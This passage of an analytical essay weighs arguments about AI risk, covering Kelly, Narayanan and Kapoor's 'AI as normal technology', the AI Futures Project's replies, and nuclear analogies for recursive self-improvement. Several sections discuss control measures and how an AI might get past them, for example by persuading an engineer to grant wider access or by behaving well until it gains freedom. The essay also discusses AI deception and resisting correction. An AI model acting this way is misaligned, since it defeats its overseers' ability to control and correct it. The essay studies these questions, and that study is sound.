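He called the drone the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He expected many more such devices soon, and thought society would have to find a way to stop people from doing harm with them. He suspected that people in the technology industry talked about autonomous algorithms partly to avoid that political problem.

In a footnote to the MIRI reply, Muehlhauser compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence. People have weaker arms than gorillas, but their intelligence let them build the printers.

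Lanier gives both attackers the same drones in his thought experiment, so his conclusion that they do the same damage follows from the setup. A cleverer attacker would prepare and respond differently. It might break into printers that the teenagers could not, trick people into supplying parts, or change the design once the police had found a defense.

Lanier's practical advice still holds despite this objection. Keeping killer drones off the market would protect people from teenagers, terrorists and AI programs without anyone first having to settle what AI can become. The advice works less well when nobody recognizes the actuator in advance. In the same footnote, Muehlhauser answered Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who had written that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. Muehlhauser pointed to the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted Knight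 Capital faster than any human could react. Their actuator was a connection to the stock market, which hardly anyone would have listed as a weapon.

### Limits to intelligence

Kelly (2017) returned to the subject at length, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. He invited readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, a parrot, a gorilla and an octopus. Nobody can, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could, but does many other things badly. Kelly also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would do nothing very well, like a Swiss Army knife. He expected engineers to create hundreds of new kinds of mind, in "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". The Cambrian explosion was the burst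 of new animal forms that began about 540 million years ago.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, which are different skills. Every major league center fielder is far better at the job than the essay's author because they are better at each of these skills. Kelly's animals show that many pairs of minds cannot be ranked, but a mind that scores higher on every dimension is smarter however the dimensions are weighted.

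A machine with no sense of smell could still be dangerous if it planned, persuaded and wrote software better than people do. Kelly's Swiss Army knife comparison also does little to support his argument, because a general machine could perform worse than every specialized program at that program's task and still outperform humans. People can now use a single language model to translate, write programs and discuss medical symptoms, although Kelly predicted that no AI would be general-purpose.

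Kelly's argument about experiments has held up better. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is. A superintelligence would therefore have to wait for many of its results. This is a good reason to doubt that it would cure cancer within hours, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could do harm using existing knowledge, or inside computers, where experiments are fast.

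Kelly called superintelligence "a remote possible existential threat" rather than an impossibility, and he supported work on giving AI human values. He compared the threat to an asteroid strike, which justifies some precautions but should not govern city planning.

Edward Geist, a historian at Stanford who worked on nuclear security, reviewed Bostrom's book for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 2015. He argued that diminishing returns from extra computing power and data would probably prevent an unstoppable superintelligence from appearing suddenly. The founders of AI had expected in the 1950s that a few basic insights would soon produce machines smarter than people, but according to Geist, researchers had found these diminishing returns by the 1980s. He did not think they would prevent human-level AI.

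Chess illustrates his point. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility must do over a thousand times as much work to look two moves further ahead, one for each side. If such a program could make itself ten times faster, the speedup would barely improve its play or its ability to make the next improvement.

Diminishing returns do not necessarily rule out an explosion, though. Suppose each step up in ability takes ten times as much research effort as the last, and effort grows tenfold every three years. Ability then rises one step every three years. But if each step makes AI so useful in research that the next tenfold increase takes half as long, the steps take three years, then eighteen months, then nine months, and the total never exceeds six years, however many steps there are. Some physical limit would eventually stop this, but it might lie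 far above human ability. Geist's history shows that each step gets harder, but we cannot learn from it how much AI will speed up AI research, because no program in that history did much of this research.

### The cost of waiting

In 2017 Zuckerberg complained that people who warned about AI were arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. The broader argument is that caution can also lead to deaths. If driverless cars halved American road deaths, as the organizers of the Puerto Rico meeting had imagined, each year of delay would mean 16,000 more deaths. On this view, those killed would be real people, unlike the imaginary victims of superintelligence.

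The argument from AI's benefits succeeds only if the danger is tiny or delay would not reduce it. By simple arithmetic, a year's delay that led to 16,000 deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing all eight billion people by more than one in 500,000. If the delay led to a million deaths worldwide, the threshold would be one in 8,000.

Most of the people Zuckerberg was criticizing were not asking for such a delay. Musk was trying to build self-driving cars, and Russell opposed a ban on basic research. Self-driving cars and programs that read X-rays don't have to be superintelligent. Zuckerberg had a good argument against slowing down all AI, but it did little to weaken the case for alignment research.

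Caution does not always slow a technology down. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four developers of driverless cars: Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla. Waymo introduced its cars conservatively and came to lead the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, but Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason for Waymo's success.

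### AI as a normal technology

Their essay, published in April 2025, is the fullest recent statement of the controllable-technology position. They use "normal technology" to mean one like electricity or the internet, so its effects may be enormous. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think that people will have decades to adapt and will not need to outwit AI to control it.

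They expect the change to take decades because a new method has little effect by itself. Companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organizations must rearrange their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly affected productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organized workers.

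People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor think that failures like this, and the regulation that follows them, will keep adoption slow in these areas.

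The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that hospitals are among the most careful buyers of software, whereas the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military.

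In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that having access to a tool is different from using it seriously. They cited a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than one percent of users used them on any given day.

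Both sides have chosen figures that suit them, but they are also measuring different things. Wages and productivity depend on average use, but a single reckless user might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the AI Futures Project's measure is more relevant to that risk. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow start proves little, because AI's effects might be gradual at first and still turn out quite unlike those of earlier technologies.

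### Control without outwitting the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to safety focuses on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Bostrom and those who share his view tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from gaining power.

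Suppose a company uses an AI to pay its bills. Engineers can give it access to only one bank account, following what security specialists call the principle of least privilege. They can add a circuit breaker that stops all payments once the total passes a limit, have a simpler program check each recipient, and make every payment reversible for a day. These safeguards work even if the AI has bad goals. They also don't require a person to approve each payment. Narayanan and Kapoor think someone given that job would soon approve payments without checking them.

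The approach depends on AI never becoming much more capable than people assisted by AI. It already has in chess, where a human partner can rarely improve on the program's move. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such cases are rare. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They deserve credit for making predictions that could turn out wrong. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because an AI that could talk an engineer into opening the other bank accounts would not need to break into them.

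The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting ability should lie at the human level. It points out that an observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters" who do much better, and websites now combine many people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view, since people improve as their tools do. Their reply is fair as long as people contribute something the tools cannot do alone.

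The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary security would stop a far more capable opponent. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad and everyone else. A good password will stop everyone else, but not Mossad. Intelligence agencies therefore do not rely on passwords alone. They also try to make sure that their own staff are not working for the enemy, and alignment would do roughly the same for an AI. The group values controls like those on the bill-paying AI, but mainly as a way to gain time while AI is still near the human level.

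Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the owner would shut it down, and nobody would trust it with anything important. Organizations extend trust in small steps, so a machine that takes orders too literally would fail long before it had much power.

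This is a convincing answer to the story of the literal-minded machine, but less so to Bostrom's worry about a machine that behaves well because it expects more freedom later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and call it "a mere engineering problem". They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch deception. Both methods help, but neither is guaranteed to work, and small steps protect people only if good behavior at one step is evidence of good behavior at the next.

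The AI Futures Project objects to setting speculative risks aside. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described people who accepted the coronavirus growth figures but still thought a global pandemic was unlikely. Waiting for certainty was a mistake then. The group concedes that many other speculative dangers have come to nothing, and it asks only that officials use their best judgment under uncertainty.

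### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from any source and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely mainly on spam filters, browsers and staff training for defense. They would also screen orders for dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. Their proposal is similar to Lanier's advice about actuators but much more detailed.

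Some of their measures, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever side is right, but others would not. Releasing models for anyone to download, for example, prevents a few companies from controlling AI but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges this and recommends such measures with caution and readiness to change course.

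Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised or clarified several points. In the 2025 guide they wrote that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that readers could accept their economic argument without accepting the one about safety. They also explained that they had said little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, such as regulation or the need for real-world tests. But in a footnote to AI as Normal Technology they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, which they thought at the time was nowhere close. The footnote has become much more important since then because AI now does a growing share of AI research.

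Their position on safety has also lost them some sympathetic readers. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) that he agreed with them about jobs but found AI's risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. Slow diffusion may therefore protect jobs without protecting anyone from misuse. For protection against misuse, they rely on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

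Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, often with better access to the systems under test, and software became safer. But in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the arrival of AI to go smoothly by default either, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. They accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, but they doubt it would help for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

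Governments can restrict a handful of companies with a single order, but resilience takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor call the policy response so far "underwhelming" and say that the American government is not known for being good at such work. If the government does not improve, they think it may have to resort to the drastic controls they oppose.

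## The nuclear comparison as a warning about surprise and scale

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. People who feared AI compared it more often with nuclear physics. They used that history to argue that leading experts can be badly wrong about what is possible, and that a process can seem controllable until it passes a threshold and runs away. They also argued that AI could do more damage than nuclear weapons, and that engineers should treat safety as part of building the machine. These claims need separate tests, because how well experts predict a technology doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

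### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus, and by 1933 he was perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist. On September 11 of that year he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that the energy from breaking up atoms was "a very poor kind of thing", as quoted in Today in Science History, and that anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine".

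The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was waiting to cross a street in London when he thought of a way it might work. Physicists had discovered the neutron only the year before. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If a neutron could split a nucleus, and the split released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight, in a nuclear chain reaction. About eighty such steps would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

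Russell used this story in his comment on Edge in November 2014. He began with March 3, 1939, when Szilard showed in an experiment that neutrons could split uranium and went home with little doubt that the world was "headed for grief", and then turned back to 1933. Brooks had just written that malevolent AI was most likely centuries away, and Russell answered that a discovery may refute an authority's denial within hours. Dafoe and Russell told the story again in 2016 and concluded that it was better "to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it". Yudkowsky (2008) had already quoted Rutherford's remark in a chapter of the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

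But Rutherford may have been right about the machine he was discussing. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that in 1933 he was talking about a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed, so the method used far more energy than it produced, as it still does. Szilard's idea replaced the protons with neutrons and the accelerator with a reaction that kept itself going, rather than making the accelerator efficient.

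The post also quotes the historian John Jenkin, who went further in a 2011 paper. Jenkin argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy, and that he talked the prospect down as "a quite deliberate policy" because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise says Rutherford feared that people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. Such a private motive is hard to prove. But if Jenkin is right, Rutherford misled the public about a danger he could see, rather than being taken by surprise. That gives the public no more reason to trust expert reassurance.

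The plainer reading is more useful for AI. Rutherford was right about one method, and his listeners thought he meant every method. Brooks's 2014 remarks about what deep learning could not do were largely correct for the networks of that year, but they were of little use for predicting what networks could do in 2024.

The phrase "a matter of hours" can also mislead, because Szilard had only an idea in September 1933 and knew of no element that would behave as it required. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium does so at the end of 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained it as fission. The first sustained chain reaction followed in 1942, the first bomb in 1945 and the first electricity from a reactor in 1951. An official who believed Rutherford in 1933 would have had more than five years to change his mind before anybody could have started on a bomb. The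 bombing of Hiroshima, however, came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, following a wartime effort with enormous spending.

A more general objection is that people repeat this story because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, and rarely repeat the many expert denials that held up. They also leave out failed forecasts of success, which have been common in AI since its founders' hopes in the 1950s. Forecasts have failed outside AI too. In 1960 three scientists fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recalled this forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* a month before the date, which has now passed with the population still finite. Judging how far to trust experts would require counting their correct denials and failed promises as well as their mistaken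 denials. In his published response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni did not discuss Rutherford. He wrote that scientists should assess statements about the risk of AI with data.

At least one case from AI fits the lesson better than Rutherford's does. In January 2016, LeCun said that a machine able to beat a Go professional probably did not exist, but DeepMind had already built one. This shows that an expert in the right field can be wrong about even the current state of the field, though it does not show how often this happens.

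Russell's argument did not depend on how often experts are wrong about what is impossible. He wrote that none of this proved that AI, "or gray goo, or strangelets", would end the world. (Gray goo is an imagined swarm of self-copying microscopic machines, and strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.) He asked only for a convincing argument that pointed to a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". The nuclear story refutes the rule that people can ignore whatever a leading expert calls impossible, because one counterexample is enough. The argument about objectives, which followed the story in Russell's comment, has to show that the danger from AI is a real possibility. His standard is also low, since strangelets arguably met it until physicists looked into them.

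A 2025 essay in UnHerd uses the same history more carefully. It asks what an educated reader should have believed in the early 1930s, when Rutherford's former collaborator Frederick Soddy thought that atomic energy could be released on a vast scale and Rutherford did not. Such a reader could not have judged the physics. The essay compares this reader to people today who hear Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, warn of extinction while LeCun, the third, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". It recommends uncertainty and some fear, though it says humanity will most likely survive. This version of the comparison does not depend on Rutherford being typical, but it treats disagreement among experts as a reason for doubt without asking whose arguments are better. A reader who cannot follow nuclear physics may be able to follow some of the arguments about AI.

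### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky followed Rutherford's remark with another episode, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) develops more fully. On December 2, 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Fermi had calculated that the pile would sustain a reaction once it had between 56 and 57 layers, so the team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, before adding layer 57.

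The key number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Some neutrons escape from the pile, some are absorbed by atoms that do not split, and others cause a fission that releases several more. If each generation has *k* times as many neutrons as the one before, the number changes by a factor of *k* to the power *n* after *n* generations.

Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). At a *k* of 0.9994, it would have halved in about as many. The two values differ by little more than a tenth of a percent. Yet after 11,550 generations, a reaction at the higher value would have grown about a thousandfold and one at the lower value would have shrunk to about a thousandth of its starting size, making the first about a million times larger than the second if they started equal.

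Someone who only watched the instruments would have had little warning of the runaway growth. Uranium releases a few neutrons on its own, and a pile below the threshold multiplies them up to a fixed level. If the supply is 100 neutrons per generation, the total settles at 100 divided by (1 − *k*), which is 1,000 when *k* is 0.9, 10,000 when it is 0.99 and 100,000 when it is 0.999. As the team pulled the last rod out six inches at a time, the count rose and leveled off after each step. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes, and by the time he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later, it had grown about 16,000-fold.

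The reaction was slow enough to stop because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of the fission fragments. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, according to Yudkowsky, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown a thousandfold in one second. Fermi knew about the delayed neutrons and stayed within the narrow range in which they controlled the rate of growth. In a bomb, *k* may be about 2.3, which multiplies the neutrons more than 4,000 times in ten generations.

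Yudkowsky then asked what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to improve AI, and described three possibilities. If *k* is below one, the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to make them, and progress fizzles out. Engineers could build an artificial version of the great mathematician John von Neumann and find that it was not worth what it cost. If *k* is slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, much as human inventions already do. He associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy might come to double every one to twelve months. If *k* is well above one and the improvements are prompt, meaning that the AI can make them without waiting for new chip factories, it quickly leaves human intelligence behind.

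He favored the third possibility and drew his evidence from biology instead of physics. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence do not become exponentially harder. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also not a deliberate design process, so its pace may be a poor guide to how fast engineers can progress.

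In a footnote, Yudkowsky wrote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intended no argument by analogy. The nuclear pile illustrates a process whose past behavior is a poor guide until somebody understands the mechanism, but it gives no evidence that AI is such a process. He also noted that if someone pushes a cadmium rod into a pile, the bricks "will not try to shove the rod back out". An AI with goals might, so its makers could not treat it as passive material. He turned to economics for a theory of agents that look for ways around obstacles.

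The picture also leaves out how long each generation lasts. Growth continues if *k* exceeds one, but its speed depends on both *k* and the length of a generation. A savings account that pays 2 percent a year has a *k* of 1.02, far higher than that of Fermi's pile, but each generation lasts a year, so the money takes 35 years to double.

### Looking for *k* in AI research

The idea of a threshold for self-improving machines is older than the debate of the 2010s. In the late 1940s von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself, and thought that it would need a certain "critical size" of complication. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he never defined this clearly, and proposes to measure it by the length of the shortest description of a machine that can copy itself. That length depends only on the machine, whereas *k* also depends on everything around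 it, just as the bricks in the 57th layer of Fermi's pile were no different from those in the first.

Economists have come closer to a usable number by asking how much better AI software eventually becomes when research effort doubles. If the software becomes twice as good, the returns, which they call *r*, are 1. If it becomes four times as good, *r* is 2. If AI systems did all the research, better software would amount to more research effort, so each gain would lead to a larger one if *r* were above 1 and a smaller one if it were below 1, the same threshold as in the pile. With an *r* of 1.5, one doubling of effort leads to 1.5 doublings of software quality, which lead to 2.25 more, and so on. With an *r* of 0.7, the successive gains are 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 doublings, shrinking toward zero.

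Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to estimate *r* for the research group Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first used the number of published papers as a measure of effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models were all above 1, but the uncertainty was large enough to include values below 1. They also did not trust the data. Language models rely on a design feature that came largely from computer vision, so a count of papers about language misses some of the work that improved them.

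They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, the company's spending on computing grew by about 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85, and the efficiency of language models by 1.1. If computing counts for two-thirds of the research input and staff for one-third, the combined input grew by about 1.15 a year, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of roughly 0.96.

A harder problem is that research needs computers for experiments, and an AI cannot copy those as it copies itself. Ho and Whitfill found that, in one standard model, this cuts the effective returns by a factor of three and puts all of their estimates below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also treats an explosion as possible only if research labor can substitute for computing power, but its baseline estimate is that it can. Ho and Whitfill want experiments to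 settle such questions. A laboratory could, for example, randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover.

Li and colleagues use a more recent central estimate of 1.386 for *r*, from Chan and others. If software quality is now doubling about every four and a half months, the simple formula reaches infinity in less than 17 months. Chan and the others treat the infinity as the point at which the model breaks down, and Li and colleagues use the figures only as an illustration. Dividing 1.386 by three, as the argument about computers would suggest, gives 0.46, which is below the threshold for an explosion. Fermi knew *k* well enough to predict which foot of rod withdrawal would make the reaction self-sustaining, but for AI, one disputed assumption about computers moves the estimate from one side of the threshold to the other.

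Li and colleagues show that if every improvement takes a fixed time to enter use, their model never reaches infinity. Progress could still keep speeding up, however. With an *r* of 1.386 and a delay of six months, the total number of doublings so far would eventually grow by about 39 percent every six months. Similarly, delayed neutrons in Fermi's Chicago pile gave him time to push the rod back in, but did not stop the reaction from growing.

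Even an ideal observer could be slow to recognize that growth had become self-sustaining. Li and colleagues consider someone who sees every useful idea as it arrives and already knows how fast ideas used to come. If each idea improves the software by 1 percent, their formula implies that this observer needs about 130 ideas to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent chance of error. By then the software is more than three times as good. Real observers see much less, and even counting ideas is not simple. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI had reported in September that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher, but Li and colleagues point out that this measures use and not *r*.

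*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) contains the closest counterpart to *k*. It multiplies the boost that better AI could give to research by the share that survives testing and deployment, then divides the result by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the possible boost is 3, half of it survives, and the rate of hardening is 2, the number is 0.75 and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If a company learns to test new ideas faster and 80 percent of the boost survives, the number rises to 1.2 without any model becoming more capable, and each improvement leads to a larger one.

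The speed of progress therefore does not prove whether AI research has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money and computers speed everything up without changing the number. In the pile, by contrast, adding bricks raised *k* because fewer neutrons escaped. The number can also fall below one again as a line of research is exhausted. Several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if each is below it on its own. If each of two companies has a number of 0.7 by itself and gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries, the pair behaves like a system at 1.2.

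In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also include the rest of the economy, since higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years. This result depends on the model's assumed settings, and Burtsev says much the same of his own scenarios.

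Several quantities in AI could play the role of *k*, all with a threshold of one. Researchers could measure what goes into them if companies allowed it, but nobody yet has a value that would persuade an opponent. Yudkowsky's warning still holds in a limited form, because a smooth graph does not show which side of the threshold AI research is on. People who think AI is controllable can equally point out that the graph does not show a threshold approaching.

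### Bigger than a bomb

Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* reproduces both Musk's August 2014 post about AI and "nukes" and a companion post, in which he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

Elon Musk repeated the nuclear comparison in March 2018 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, saying that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. This time he made an exception for narrow AI, the kind that does one job such as driving a car. He expected it to eliminate jobs and produce better weapons but did not think it threatened the human species. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) reports that he also said at the event that AI "scares the hell out of me" and that a public body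 should oversee its development.

The exception makes the claim clearer and also harder to test. Musk was comparing nuclear warheads, whose individual energy physicists can state in tons of TNT, with a machine that nobody had built. Danger, in the ordinary sense, depends on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Superintelligence might well be worse than nuclear war if it killed everyone, but Musk gave no figure for how likely that was.

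Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The comparison is as much about the children as the bomb, because he thought that humanity's power was growing faster than its good sense and that, among so many people, someone foolish was bound to press the button. The image illustrates his argument well, but readers must already accept that AI is like a bomb.

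The nuclear episode that best matches the fear of extinction took place during the Second World War at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bombs. Physicists there asked whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A bomb makes the air around it extremely hot, and at high enough temperatures nitrogen nuclei could fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the next layer of air and spread the reaction around the planet.

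Here too a ratio had to exceed one, because the reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Hot electrons lose energy by giving off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946 and concluded that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", whatever the temperature. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of their abstract.

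They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, and they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation they assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch, and still found that the atmosphere would not ignite. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the Earth. They found that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, together with a bomb of 20 million megatons.

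By the first test, in July 1945, the matter had become a joke. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Fermi took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later thought the talk had calmed people's nerves. Still, the 1946 report ended less confidently than it began. It allowed for the distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called further work "highly desirable".

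The claim many people have heard, that the physicists put the chance at three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine interview. In it, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the risk had been greater than that. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation that could have produced the number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

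Kent was more troubled that Compton apparently found such a risk acceptable. With eight billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. Kent wrote about it because physicists had recently defended a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, against the fear that it would make strangelets. One group's first draft said that a possible risk of as much as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the remark after Kent objected. It thought the theoretical arguments against strangelets were strong enough anyway, and its figures were upper limits, not estimates. But physicists who are right about the physics can still be careless about how much risk other people should bear. *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs RHIC Review* summarizes a post in which Yudkowsky compared the collider review with the secret report of 1946. He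 thought the report was a genuine inquiry and the review was public relations.

Estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm in September 2026 when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or more. Ten percent is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark urges AI companies to calculate the risk as physicists did before the first nuclear test, and says he calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

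His request is reasonable, but nobody can yet do for AI what Konopinski and his colleagues did for nitrogen. They could use the worst plausible value for every unknown quantity and still get a reassuring answer. For AI, the answer is catastrophe if we assume that its goals are badly wrong and that it can escape, and no danger if we assume the best. The result depends almost entirely on quantities that nobody has measured, so estimates of 90 percent and 10 percent both reflect the assumptions behind them more than the ignition report reflected Teller's.

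Existing mathematical models include one by Li and colleagues, which describes a race between AI's capability and people's ability to oversee it. They find that when a company spends a fixed share of its effort on oversight, the size of that share usually doesn't affect whether capability or oversight wins in the long run. The outcome depends on how each kind of research responds to further effort. This result is important if correct, but applying it to a real company would require measuring two exponents in the model.

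For now, AI developers rely on tests. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without help, but added that more research was needed. The ignition report ends in much the same way. But a test covers only the model tested, unlike the physicists' general argument, which covered every bomb then planned.

The ignition story also supports the view that the danger is overblown. Some of the best physicists of the time took seriously the possibility that their work would kill everyone, examined it, and correctly concluded that it would not. A frightening hypothesis from distinguished people can be false, as can a reassuring remark from Rutherford. In both cases, people found the answer by examining the mechanism rather than relying on the speaker's reputation.

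### Containment and meltdown

Russell ended his comment on Edge more cheerfully than he began it, seeing cause for optimism if his colleagues accepted alignment as their own job. He compared it to fusion research, where containment is simply part of the work. A fusion reactor heats hydrogen to more than 100 million degrees, and because no solid wall could withstand direct contact with it, most designs hold it in place with magnetic fields. Nobody regards the people who work on those magnets as opponents of fusion, and Russell wanted his field to think of alignment in the same way.

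The comparison with fusion is too favorable to AI companies, though, because a fusion reactor cannot work without containment. If the magnets fail, the hydrogen touches the wall, cools, and stops reacting. Fusion companies must therefore solve containment or have nothing to sell. AI companies are only partly in that position. A chatbot that ignores its users' requests is worthless, so companies have strong reasons to make their products do what customers ask. They have weaker reasons to find out how a system would behave if it had the power to resist correction, because they can earn money from it for years before anyone learns the answer.

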